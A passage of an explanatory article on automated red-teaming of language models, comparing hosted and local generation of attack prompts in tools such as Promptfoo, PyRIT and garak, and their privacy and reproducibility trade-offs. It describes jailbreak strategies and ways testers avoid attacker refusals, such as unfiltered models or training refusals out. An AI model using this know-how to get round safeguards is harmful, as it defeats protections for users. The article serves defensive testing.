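# Hosted and local generation of adversarial prompts in automated red-teaming: data exposure and reproducibility

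## How automated red-teaming works and where attack prompts are generated

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a hostile user does. Security teams have long done this to computer networks. Testers of artificial intelligence mostly do it by sending text to a large language model (LLM), or to an application that runs on one, that might make it reveal private data, give dangerous instructions or insult a customer. Such an input is called an attack prompt, or adversarial prompt, and the model or application under test is the target. OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming* presents the practice alongside ordinary evaluations, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, while red-teaming tests how it behaves when the input is hostile, abusive or unexpected.

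*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by a consultant at the security firm NVISO, separates security testing from content testing. A security test might catch a chatbot that opens a confidential file for an unauthorized user. A content test looks for hateful, biased or otherwise unwanted text. The same tools can run both kinds of test.

People first did red-teaming by hand, which did not scale. Fox (2025) argues in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* that most companies lack the money and expertise to have a human team attack every application again after each model or prompt change. The same model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a prompt that failed several times may work on the next try, and a human tester would have to keep resending it.

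Early automated tools sent fixed lists of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents* (Klein, 2025) describes the next step, in which tools generated attacks from the context of the application under test. Open-source frameworks such as Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and Promptfoo now offer a very large catalogue of techniques, and some testers let an AI agent choose among them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes one such agent, from the security firm Dreadnode. Using it, a single operator went from a goal in plain language to 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in roughly three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful goals, and the reported success rate was 85 percent. The speed is more useful to know than the success rate, which is weak evidence about current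 frontier models because a comprehensive assessment would take days and Llama Scout dates from April 2025.

Promptfoo is a good example because it is widely used and its documentation states where each step runs. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by its founders Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool and 130,000 are active each month. In March 2026, Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* reported the acquisition. The code remains open source. OpenAI may therefore be the company behind both a user's testing tool and the model that writes the attacks.

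### One run, step by step

In an invented example, a clinic has a booking assistant, a chatbot that makes and cancels appointments, answers questions about opening hours and can look up a patient's own bookings. The clinic's tester writes 50 harmful goals, such as getting the assistant to reveal another patient's appointment or recommend a dose of a prescription drug. The tester runs the test in January and again in June, after the developers have changed the assistant, to find out whether it has become safer.

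The run starts with a description of the target, which the tester enters in Promptfoo's "purpose" field. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* includes a sample for a healthcare assistant that is close to what the clinic would write. The sample lists the assistant's features, the records it can reach and those it must not, the kinds of user, the security measures and the format of patient and prescription numbers. Testers can leave the field empty, but Promptfoo's *Getting started* advises against it because a specific description significantly improves both the attacks and the grading. A description that specific is therefore also a fairly good guide to attacking the clinic.

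A language model, called the attacker model, then receives the description and a type of failure to aim for, and returns attack prompts. In Promptfoo, modules called plugins each cover one type of failure, such as privacy violations or unauthorised access to data, and each produces five tests unless the tester changes the number. A full run yields several hundred inputs, which the tool saves to a file before it sends anything to the target. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that uses PyRIT, starts instead from a curated set of harmful requests. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* describes a basic scan that takes ten prompts in each of four risk categories, for a total of 40.

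The tool then delivers the prompts, either as they are or after applying what Promptfoo calls a strategy, such as encoding the request in Base64, translating it, wrapping it in a role-play, or spreading it over several turns of conversation. Some of these changes need no model. Microsoft rates an encoding as an "easy" attack because a few lines of ordinary code can do it, and rewording a request into the past tense as "moderate" because it takes another generative model. The prompts reach the target through its normal interface, often a web address that accepts messages and sometimes a web page, where an automated browser types them in as a patient would.

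The responses go to a grader, the model or rule that decides whether each one counts as a failure. When the grader is a language model, it receives the prompt, the response and the grading criteria, and returns a verdict with a reason. Graders make mistakes. In the NVISO consultant's demonstration against a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, the grader passed 93 percent of the test cases. The consultant then read the results by hand, found one successful attack that the grader had missed, and corrected the figure to 87 percent. Those percentages fit a run of 15 test cases, in which a single wrong verdict moves the score by almost seven points. With the clinic's 50 goals, it would move the score by two points.

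The last step is the report, and its main figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals for which the grader records at least one successful attack within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, though researchers usually report a share of goals. Microsoft, however, defines its ASR as successful attacks divided by total attacks.

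The two definitions can give very different rates. Suppose that in January the clinic's tester makes ten attempts at each of the 50 goals, or 500 in all, and that 30 attempts succeed, spread over 20 goals. Counted by goal, the ASR is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. Counted by attempt, it is 30 out of 500, or 6 percent. The number of attempts matters just as much. If an attack on some goal works one time in twenty, a single try succeeds 5 percent of the time, while at least one of ten independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40 percent. An ASR therefore means little without the number of attempts, and comparing two rates fairly also requires meeting other, stricter conditions.

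This care was unnecessary when red-teaming only produced examples of bad behaviour for developers to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a shift from that qualitative use towards measurement, where people compare different systems or the same system before and after a fix. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a widely followed security nonprofit, likewise emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The clinic wants to make this kind of comparison. If its ASR falls between January and June, the assistant may have improved, but the attacker model may also have got worse at attacking, or the grader may have become more lenient.

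### Three roles in up to three places

The attacker model, the target and the grader are separate parts that a tester can run in different places, so changing the target does not change the source of the attacks. In PyRIT, Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack* class has separate settings for the target, the adversarial model and the scorer, which is PyRIT's word for the grader. Promptfoo also has a setting for the attacker model that is independent of the target.

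A remote model can write attacks on a model that runs on local software, as happened in two of the three scans in Fox's test of a shopping assistant. The attacker model ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fox pointed the assistant at three different models in turn, one on Azure and two through Ollama, a program that runs downloadable models on the user's computer. The ASR was 0 percent for the Azure model, GPT-4o mini, and 2 and 12.5 percent for the two on Ollama.

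Generation can also be local while grading is hosted. GenAIScript, a Microsoft scripting tool that can launch Promptfoo, turns remote generation off by default, but Microsoft notes that the grader must be a model from OpenAI or Azure OpenAI. A clinic with this set-up could generate every attack prompt on site and still send all of the assistant's replies to an outside company for grading. The location of a red-team run therefore has to be established separately for each role.

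### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the attacker model writes the prompts and the tool stores them before the test begins, so the target's replies don't affect later prompts. An adaptive attack changes in response to those replies. In the simplest version in PyRIT, as Microsoft describes it, the adversarial model generates a prompt, the target responds, and a scorer judges the progress. This repeats up to a limit on the number of turns, ten by default. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a similar loop. The client (the part of the tool on the tester's machine) requests an attack from a cloud service, sends it to the target and evaluates the response. If the attack fails, the client generates a follow-up, supplying context from the earlier attempts, until an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

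This loop cannot run without the target's replies. Suppose the clinic's assistant refuses to reveal an appointment and explains that it first needs the patient's date of birth. An adaptive attacker model can use that explanation in its next prompt. Dou and Yang (2026) argue in *AJAR* that adaptive attacks work because they can react to refusals and revise their strategy. The attacker model has no direct connection to the assistant, so it learns about the refusal only from the text that the tool puts into the next request. If the attacker model runs on someone else's server, the tool sends the assistant's replies to that server every turn.

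NVISO's consultant cites research in which one adaptive method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needed 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o. At that rate, the clinic's 50 goals would produce about 800 replies, many of which would be used to write further prompts. In a static run, the attacker model receives no replies, but a remote grader still would.

Static attacks are also easier to repeat than adaptive ones. The clinic can save January's static prompts as a frozen attack set and send exactly the same text in June, even if the model that wrote it no longer exists. An adaptive attack can't be saved this way, because the assistant gives different replies in June and the follow-up prompts have to fit them. To repeat the January procedure, the tester needs the January attacker model or one that behaves like it. Whether the January model is still available depends largely on who was running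 it.

### Where generation can run

The attacker model can run in four kinds of place, and Promptfoo alone can reach all of them.

| Where generation runs | Who operates the attacker model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | The maker of the red-teaming tool, on its own servers | Promptfoo's remote generation service |
| Provider-hosted | A model company, whose API the tester calls under the tester's own account | OpenAI's API, Azure or Amazon Bedrock |
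| Rented servers | The tester, on a cloud company's machines | An open-weight model on a rented graphics processor, with vLLM as the serving software |
| The tester's own hardware | The tester | An open-weight model on an office workstation, with Ollama |

In hosted generation, a vendor or provider operates the attacker model, while in local generation the model runs on machines the tester controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

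Some arrangements are hard to classify. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is better labeled vendor-hosted than provider-hosted, because Microsoft makes the tool as well as supplying the fine-tuned adversarial model, which the tester reaches through an Azure account. A tester who calls an open-weight model through another company's API is also using a hosted model, and that company decides when to update or retire it. Generation on a rented server counts as local because the tester picks the weights and keeps the logs, but someone else owns the hardware, and a strict hospital security officer might well object. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists an enterprise edition that runs inside the customer's network instead of on the vendor's servers, with no outside connection and with its own models for every plugin.

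### What "local" can mean

When a vendor describes a red-teaming tool as running locally, it often means only the program that organises a run. This program reads a configuration file, passes text back and forth and writes a report, and it is small enough to run on any laptop. The attacker model may be hundreds of times larger and run in a data centre.

When a tester has set up no model account, Promptfoo's own servers generate the attack prompts and grade the results, as the company's data-handling page explains. That page lists evaluation of the target as always local, and generation and grading as local or remote depending on the configuration. Promptfoo's README, the front page of its code repository, states only that evaluations "run 100% locally - your prompts never leave your machine". Its *Frequently asked questions* is more exact, stating that the source code runs on the user's machine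 and that calls to language models go directly to the provider, but it is still incomplete for red-teaming because it leaves out Promptfoo's servers.

The setting that Promptfoo describes as forcing "100% local generation" switches off Promptfoo's remote service for generation. The tester must then supply a model, and if that model is OpenAI's, called with the tester's own key, the attack prompts still come from a remote server. Microsoft's instructions for running its agent "locally" require an Azure project and Azure credentials. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)* presents the cloud version as the choice for larger scans. The two versions differ in where the agent's code runs, but both use an adversarial model hosted in Azure.

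The clinic therefore learns very little from "we ran it locally" unless it also knows which machine held the attacker model's weights and which held the grader's.

Testers can generate attack prompts with a hosted model, a local model or both. Supporters of hosted generation would let a tool vendor or model company run the attacker model, because these companies can maintain a stronger attacker than most testers could run themselves. Supporters of local generation would keep the weights on machines they control, so that the harmful test content stays with them and the attacker model changes only when they change it. Others would split the work, for example by having a hosted model write general attack prompts in advance and a local model handle every exchange that contains the real target's replies.

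## The case for hosted generation

Supporters of hosted generation argue mainly that it produces better attacks. Promptfoo's tool offers both hosted and local generation, and the company recommends hosted. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* describes its remote service as "optimized for high-quality, diverse test cases", and *About the Grader* claims that remote generation "produces significantly better attacks than local models". Testers can switch the remote service off, but Promptfoo's configuration guide warns that the quality of local generation depends greatly on the model they choose and "is generally low for most models".

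Promptfoo publishes no measurements alongside these claims and doesn't name the local models it has in mind. The claims are more believable because the company also tells users that grading works well on a local model and suggests doing it there to save money. A vendor that only wanted more traffic on its servers would have little reason to say so.

Diversity matters because a tester learns little more from five versions of the same attack than from one. If the clinic's attacker model writes five polite requests for another patient's appointment time, the booking assistant will probably refuse all five for the same reason. A better set might include a caller who claims to be the patient's daughter and a message that hides the request in a complaint about a bill.

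### Why a vendor's model might attack better

A vendor can train a model specifically to generate adversarial prompts. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* describes each of its 157 plugins as "a trained model that produces malicious payloads". That is plausible for many of them, but it can't be literally true of all, because eleven are ready-made collections of prompts from research datasets and others use whatever model the tester supplies.

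A general-purpose model is hard to use as an attacker because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a request for attack prompts looks a lot like one. Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors* lists refusals by the tester's chosen model first among the common reasons a scan produces fewer tests than requested. The *Red teaming quickstart* for Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, also warns that the default attacker, a Claude model on Amazon Bedrock, can refuse the role, and that these refusals show up as errored attacks. If the clinic asks for 50 attack prompts and gets 30, the missing 20 are probably the most harmful ones, and its ASR will cover only the milder attacks.

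Refusals are a reason to prefer vendor-hosted generation in particular. A tester who uses another hosted model, such as Claude on Bedrock or one called through a model company's API, can run into them just as easily as a tester who downloads a model.

The tester's account may also be at risk. Promptfoo warns in its configuration guide that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases, and it recommends its default provider, OpenAI, instead. For the clinic, a suspension could do more damage than a failed test, because the booking assistant might depend on the same account. When the vendor generates the prompts on its own servers, it doesn't use the clinic's account with a model company to write them. Promptfoo's documentation doesn't establish how often providers refuse or suspend testers, or how well local models perform when measured.

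### Less work for the tester

Hosted generation also saves the tester a good deal of work. A tester can install Promptfoo on an ordinary laptop and start a scan without renting a graphics processor or opening an account with a model company. According to Promptfoo, running models locally removes the dependence on cloud services but takes more computing power.

Hosted generation also leaves the vendor to keep the attacker up to date. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* explains that fixed techniques such as encodings are easy to detect and that model developers often patch them. A vendor can add new techniques on its own servers, and every user gets them at the next scan. Promptfoo gives "the latest improvements" as a reason for preferring remote generation for its cloud customers. With local generation, the clinic would have to follow the research itself, or at least notice when its model had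 fallen behind.

Promptfoo's documentation shows how quickly a hand-picked attacker model becomes outdated. Its configuration guide still recommends "a state-of-the-art model such as GPT 4.1" but gives GPT-5 as the default, and an example elsewhere in the documentation uses GPT-5.6. Automatic updates have a drawback for the clinic, though, which wants to use the same attacker in June as in January.

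Promptfoo also caps the number of messages that an open-source user can send to a target, and at the limit the user may get an error that blocks further hosted generation. Messages to the target count towards the cap even when the attacker model runs on the tester's own machine, so local generation does not avoid it. Corporate firewalls may also block a service that produces harmful text. Promptfoo's suggestions include asking the IT department to allow the connection and trying a personal network or a mobile hotspot, though the clinic's security officer would presumably object to the last two.

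### Where Promptfoo sends each request

Promptfoo's configuration guide gives two defaults for generating attacks, the tester's OpenAI key and a remote service. Each is correct for some testers, because the default depends on which accounts Promptfoo finds on their machine.

| What the tester has set up | Where ordinary attack prompts come from | Tests that need Promptfoo's servers |
|---|---|---|
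| No API key and no ChatGPT login | Promptfoo's servers | Run there |
| An OpenAI key | OpenAI, under the tester's account | Still run on Promptfoo's servers |
| A ChatGPT login through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | OpenAI, under the tester's subscription | Still run on Promptfoo's servers |
| A login to Promptfoo Cloud, the vendor's online service, with or without an OpenAI key | Promptfoo's servers | Run there |
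| Remote generation switched off | A model that the tester supplies | Unavailable |

Grading generally follows the same route as generation. According to Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex SDK*, the tool uses a ChatGPT login automatically only when it finds no higher-ranking API credentials. The tester may therefore never have chosen a route. Someone who installed Codex for programming and now runs a first red-team scan will send the work to OpenAI under their ChatGPT subscription, while a colleague without Codex will send it to Promptfoo.

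The cloud login is the easiest route to miss, because a tester who has set an OpenAI key may reasonably expect that key to decide where generation happens. Promptfoo instead uses its own servers for anyone logged in to its cloud, unless the switch that turns off remote generation is set. DagsHub's *remoteGeneration.test.ts*, a mirror of the tool's test code from 2025, confirms this order of precedence. The switch also overrides a command-line option that, according to Promptfoo's *Command line*, forces remote inference wherever possible.

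Promptfoo has one switch that turns off remote generation in general and another that turns it off only for red-teaming. The second leaves a separate simulated-user feature running remotely. Promptfoo cautions on its data-handling page that even the general switch doesn't guarantee network isolation.

### What runs only on Promptfoo's servers

Of the 157 plugins, Promptfoo marks 115 as using remote inference in the free edition. They include:

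- nearly all the plugins for harmful content, such as hate speech, self-harm, weapons and illegal drugs;
- the bias plugins, and industry sets for medicine, pharmacy, finance, insurance, telecoms and real estate;
- many security tests, including unauthorised data access, privilege escalation, indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the target reads) and all the tests for coding agents;
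- tests for competitor endorsements, off-topic use and attempts to override the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

The remaining 42 plugins can work without Promptfoo's servers. Besides the eleven datasets, they include tests for leaks of personal data, enforcement of user roles, database injection and extraction of the system prompt. Two custom plugins let testers write their own rules or prompts. The exact count is uncertain because Promptfoo doesn't mark its four e-commerce plugins as remote-only in the plugin list but describes them that way on its data-handling page.

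The clinic would keep about half of the tests it needs. It could still use the personal-data and user-role plugins to test whether the assistant reveals another patient's details. The medical and pharmacy plugins, and the one for unqualified specialist advice, would be unavailable, so no ready-made plugin would check whether the assistant recommends a dose of a prescription drug. The clinic could write a rule against this in the custom-policy plugin and have its own model generate the attacks. The quality of the attacks would then depend on that model, which is the weakness Promptfoo warns about.

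Strategies divide in a similar way. Promptfoo marks eleven as remote in its strategy list but only nine of those on its data-handling page: audio encoding, academic citation, a gradient-based attack called GCG, the multi-turn attacker GOAT, a method based on rating scales, and the strategies named composite, meta, hydra and goblin. The other two are best-of-N, which tries many variations in parallel, and authoritative markup injection, which hides a request in official-looking formatting.

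### What a default scan loses

Promptfoo's default strategies are `basic`, `jailbreak:meta` and `jailbreak:composite`. The `basic` strategy sends each plugin's prompts unchanged. The other two need Promptfoo's servers, so a tester who turns off remote generation and changes nothing else is left with `basic` and whichever default plugins can still run.

Turning off remote generation can remove most of the attacks from a test. According to Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy*, the meta strategy tries different types of attack, remembers which ones failed and makes up to ten attempts by default. Suppose the clinic runs ten plugins with five prompts each. The `basic` strategy sends 50 messages, while `jailbreak:meta` can send up to 500 more and `jailbreak:composite` adds its own. With remote generation off, the clinic sends only the 50 basic messages, none of which responds to anything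 the assistant has said, so the assistant would probably look much safer even though it hadn't changed.

The tester can make up for some of this by choosing other strategies. Promptfoo suggests the plain `jailbreak` strategy to people without cloud access. The substitutes look effective by the company's estimates of how much each strategy raises the attack success rate.

| Strategy | How it attacks | Needs Promptfoo's servers | Promptfoo's estimate of the increase in ASR |
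|---|---|---|---|
| `basic` (default) | Sends the original prompt | No | None |
| `jailbreak:composite` (default) | Chains several published techniques | Yes | 60–80% |
| `jailbreak:meta` (default) | Switches between types of attack, with memory | Yes | 70–90% |
| `jailbreak:hydra` | Holds an adaptive conversation over several turns | Yes | 70–90% |
| `jailbreak` | Refines one prompt repeatedly | No | 60–80% |
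| `jailbreak:tree` | Branches into many variations | No | 60–80% |
| `crescendo` | Escalates gradually over several turns | No | 70–90% |

On these figures, a tester could replace `jailbreak:composite` with `jailbreak` and `jailbreak:meta` with `crescendo` and lose nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that remote attacks are significantly better. But the estimates are rough, since Promptfoo gives whole groups of techniques the same range, which looks more like a rule of thumb than experimental results. A strategy such as `crescendo` also needs an attacker model to write every turn, and a small local model may write poor ones. In that case, the advantage Promptfoo claims would come more from its models than from its techniques, and the table doesn't separate the two.

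### Which model writes the attacks?

Testers who want to choose their own attacker model use the `redteam.provider` setting, which Promptfoo has described in incompatible ways. The November 2026 version of the configuration guide says the setting specifies the attacker model and controls both generation and grading. *About the Grader* says the same. The late July 2026 version of *Configuring Inference* says the setting controls how results are graded, "not how probes [attack prompts] are generated".

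In the October version of its data-handling page, Promptfoo describes the setting as a way to choose a different provider for grading, and its example is an Anthropic model. If the setting also controls generation, a tester who copied the example would generate attack prompts on an Anthropic account, which could get the account disabled, according to the configuration guide.

The examples partly explain the conflict. The example in *Configuring Inference* uses a hate-speech plugin, which runs on Promptfoo's servers whatever the tester sets, so the chosen model can only grade. *About the Grader* illustrates a fully local test with the same plugin and one for excessive agency (an assistant taking more initiative than it should), but going by the plugin list, only the excessive-agency plugin could run locally. Most likely, `redteam.provider` sets the grader for every plugin and the attacker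 model only for plugins that can run outside Promptfoo's servers.

Promptfoo's advice for saving money without losing attack quality is puzzling. The company suggests naming a local model in `redteam.provider` for grading and leaving remote generation on. If the setting controls both grading and generation, the local model would also write the ordinary attack prompts, and their quality would drop. The 2025 test code covers the cloud login, the OpenAI key, the command-line option and the off switch, but has no case for `redteam.provider`. Naming a local model may therefore not be enough to stop remote generation, so a tester who wants local attacks should also use the off switch. The clinic can check its own version by blocking Promptfoo's server at the firewall and seeing which tests still appear.

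### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March, in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*, that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform businesses use to create and run AI agents. According to a notice in an earlier version of Promptfoo's README, dated 16 March, the company had joined OpenAI. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* that it was winding down its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

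An AI developer therefore owns a tool that people use to test its rivals' models, and some of those people work for the rivals. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports, based on Promptfoo's website, that teams at Anthropic and Google use the tool, and argues that developers adopted it on the understanding that it belonged to no single vendor.

Both companies have made commitments to these users. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project, and The Next Web reports a pledge to keep the current licence. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that they would maintain the tool for "any AI model or application" and keep supporting a diverse range of providers. Promptfoo's current README still lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify the code, and advertises support for Anthropic, Azure, Bedrock and Ollama as well as OpenAI.

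If OpenAI neglected the project, the licence would let other developers continue developing the local program from its last public version. They couldn't do the same for the hosted attacker models behind the 115 remote plugins. The founders promise continuity of service, but users would have to rely on that promise because they have no copy of the models.

Promptfoo's servers now belong to OpenAI, so every default route ends at OpenAI. If the clinic's assistant runs on Claude or Gemini, OpenAI is a competitor of the clinic's supplier, yet it writes the attacks and, unless the clinic changes the grader, also decides which ones succeeded.

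OpenAI would have a commercial reason to prefer a tool that found more failures in rival models than in its own, and testers can't inspect the hosted models the way they can inspect the open code. None of this shows that OpenAI has biased the tool or will do so. Testers can also rerun the same targets with an attacker model and a grader from another company and compare the results.

The main advocates of hosted generation also sell it or something close to it. Promptfoo gives open-source users a capped service and offers larger plans to businesses. OpenAI charges for the API calls that Promptfoo recommends to testers who bring their own key. Neither company is a neutral judge of whether testers could do as well by themselves.

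Promptfoo's on-site enterprise edition further complicates the argument that hosted generation produces better attacks. If the attacks are better, it is because of the models Promptfoo has built, which can also run on a customer's machines. Users of the free edition have to send their work to Promptfoo's servers because the company doesn't let them download those models.

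## The case for local generation, and for mixing the two

Local generation with a downloaded open-weight model keeps the attack prompts and the description of the target on the organisation's own machines. The weights stay the same until the tester replaces them, and no outside company can refuse the work, withdraw the model or close the account.

Privacy matters most for the description, which can be very detailed. *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, which documents a feature of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, tells customers to name people and products in any harm category they define. In its example, an invented bank wants to test whether its chatbot discusses executive pay, and the category description names the chief executive, the finance chief and the technology chief. The clinic's description might name its doctors. Local generation leaves that text no more exposed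 than the clinic's other files.

Stored weights also don't change. If the clinic keeps the January weights and the software that ran them, it can load the same attacker model in June or in five years, although getting the same prompts from it is harder. A hosted service doesn't guarantee that even its settings will stay available. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, which documents the models that work with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, Anthropic has rejected requests that set the temperature or two related settings since an API version dated 21 October 2026. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. A tester who fixed it in January can't do so through the current version, but can still control all three settings on a local model.

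UK AISI also describes how Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests separately from the model, can decline a request to a Claude 5 model. Inspect has an option to pass declined requests to another Claude model, which keeps the run going but means that some of the attack prompts come from a different attacker model. No provider's classifier screens requests to a downloaded model. The model may still refuse because its safety training is in the weights, but the tester can pick a model that refuses less or train the refusals out. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* recommends an "unfiltered model" as the attacker in PyRIT for this reason. Whether such a model attacks as well as a hosted one is disputed.

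### How far today's tools go

Many tools support local generation, but few require it. The strongest demand comes from organisations that run air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Hayes and Ibrahim Bathusha (2025) say in *Benchmarking with GuideLLM in air-gapped OpenShift clusters* that being able to deploy and benchmark language models on such systems is critical for enterprises in highly regulated sectors. Both write for Red Hat, which sells software for this purpose.

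For Red Hat's risk assessment feature, the customer supplies the address of every model: the target, the model that writes the test prompts, the judge and, for adaptive attacks, an attacker and an evaluator. All of them can run on the customer's own cluster. One attack translates prompts into Mandarin, so a cluster without internet access needs the translation models copied in beforehand or has to skip that attack. Red Hat labels the feature a preview and advises against using it in production.

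If the customer doesn't name an attacker model for the adaptive attack, Red Hat's software defaults to the judge model, so the same model writes the attacks and decides whether they worked. The documentation for NVIDIA's garak, which Red Hat's assessment runs on, recommends different models for attacker, target and judge, because sharing a model between roles can hide successful attacks.

garak itself mostly chooses small local attackers. Its attack modules are called probes, and each one that needs an attacker model has its own default.

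| garak probe | What it does | Default attacker model | Runs in a default scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| atkgen | Tries to provoke toxic replies | A fine-tuned GPT-2, on the tester's machine | Yes |
| TAP and PAIR | Refine a jailbreak over repeated attempts | Ministral 8B, on the tester's machine | No |
| GOAT | Holds an adaptive conversation | Qwen3 4B Thinking, on the tester's machine | No |
| FITD | Escalates from harmless to harmful requests | Mixtral 8x22B, through NVIDIA's NIM service | No |
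| TAPCached | Replays saved TAP prompts | None | Yes |

garak's version of TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is only partly local. Ministral writes the attacks on the tester's machine, but a second model, the evaluator, ranks them by how well they are doing, and the default evaluator is OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. A clinic that ran this probe unchanged would therefore send its attacks to OpenAI. FITD may be local or hosted, since garak can reach NIM models on NVIDIA's website or on the tester's own servers. garak requires an API key in both cases, so the tester can't use the key to determine where the model is.

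PyRIT lets the user choose between hosted and local generation. Microsoft's *Populating Secrets* shows three settings, for an address, a key and a model name, that can point to OpenAI, Azure or Ollama on the same computer. All three names begin with "OPENAI", even when the model runs on a laptop. Microsoft's local example is Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now a poor choice of attacker. For one PyRIT scenario, Microsoft's reference page says that if the user names no attacker model, PyRIT uses an OpenAI connection built from the user's settings.

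Some professional testers run PyRIT's attacker locally. In *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, a researcher at the security firm NCC Group reports frequently using Ollama for this role. The sample run in Microsoft's *Benchmark Scenarios* instead uses a hosted model, a GPT-4o deployment on Azure with "nilfilter" in its name, which suggests that Microsoft turned the content filters off. That deployment served as attacker, target and scorer, and 25 percent of its 24 attacks succeeded. The result is little evidence of how well GPT-4o performs as an attacker. However, the benchmark runs the same attacks with several attacker models and reports an ASR for each, so the clinic could use it to compare a local model with a hosted one on its own assistant.

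Microsoft's GenAIScript does not use remote generation by default, but this is weaker evidence for local generation than it appears. Grading still goes to OpenAI or Azure OpenAI, so the default reflects a preference about whose cloud to use. According to Microsoft's *Red Team*, a user who wants Promptfoo's remote service has to run Promptfoo's own command-line program with the configuration file that GenAIScript produces.

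Promptfoo sells the strictest version of local generation as its on-site enterprise edition, the only one of its three products that it lists with network isolation. It tells users of the free edition who need strict isolation to block outgoing traffic themselves or buy the on-site edition. Promptfoo is strongly committed to hosted generation, so its decision to sell this edition too is fairly good evidence that some customers won't accept anything else.

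Academic researchers have a technical reason to have a model's weights. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 red-teaming methods on 33 target models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours, and published the code. One of the best-known methods, GCG, searches for text that breaks a model by calculating how each change to the prompt would alter the output. This requires the model's weights, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. Testers therefore have to run GCG on a downloaded model, and can then try the resulting text on a hosted target.

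### What local generation costs

The first obstacle to local generation is memory. The memory a model's weights need is the number of parameters times the size of each. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and 35 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). Quantisation makes this reduction by rounding the parameters to fewer digits, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

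A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, and NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre card, has 80 GB. The 16-bit version therefore needs two H100s, while the 4-bit version fits on one H100 or across two consumer cards. garak's small default models, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B, need only 16 GB and 8 GB at 16 bits. Mixtral 8x22B, with 141 billion parameters, would need 282 GB at 16 bits, which may be why garak accesses it through a service.

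The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 MB per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB, which is easy to fit. But a tester who wants results the same afternoon will want to run many conversations at once, and twenty take 52 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

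Adaptive attacks need more memory than static ones. In a static run, the clinic can load the attacker model, write all the prompts, unload it and then load a grader into the same memory. An adaptive run needs both models loaded throughout, because each verdict shapes the next prompt. Two different 70-billion-parameter models at 4 bits take 70 GB together, before working memory. TAP uses three models, counting the target. According to garak, hardware requirements "can be quite high" when they all run on one machine, and the evaluator has to be particularly good.

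Someone also has to maintain the local system. Modular's *On-prem LLM deployments*, a handbook from a company that sells AI infrastructure software, describes teams on their own premises as responsible for everything from graphics processors and networking to scaling and monitoring, which creates "serious engineering challenges". A hospital group might have the staff for that, but a clinic with one IT person doesn't. The simplest setup is easy, though, and OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss locally with Ollama* shows how to download its 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter open-weight models and start one with a couple of commands. The model then accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's hosted API, so a tool written for one usually works with the other.

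Running on an air-gapped network also takes preparation. garak downloads large files such as models when it needs them, often from Hugging Face, a public library of models and data. GOAT fetches its default list of harmful goals from the same place. The first scan would fail until somebody had copied those files onto the network.

The organisation also has to store the results safely. garak writes every attempt to a report file and collects the successful ones in a separate "hit log". For the clinic, that log would be a list of working attacks on its assistant, and it would also contain a real patient's appointment if a test exposed one. garak comes with a warning that its toxicity attacker may write highly toxic prompts, and with advice not to spend long reading the logs. PyRIT keeps all conversations and scores in a database, which according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* can be either SQLite,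 a file on the tester's machine, or Azure SQL. A tester who picks Azure SQL sends the whole record to Microsoft's cloud, even if the attacker model runs locally.

Hosted generation leaves similar files on the tester's computer, so only part of this burden comes from local generation. Local generation adds the attacker model itself, which was chosen or altered to write harmful text on request. The clinic should restrict who can use the model, since an employee could ask it for things unrelated to testing.

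### Splitting the tests by category

Most testers don't need the same protection for every test. One mixed arrangement uses a hosted model for routine categories and a local model for sensitive ones. The tester can then use the vendor's attacks, which may be better, where privacy matters least.

A test can be sensitive because it reveals something about the organisation or because its content is extremely harmful, and these two reasons often apply to different tests.

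| Test of the clinic's assistant | Does the request describe the clinic? | Might a provider object to it? | Sensible place to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting another patient's appointment | Yes, in detail | Possibly | Local |
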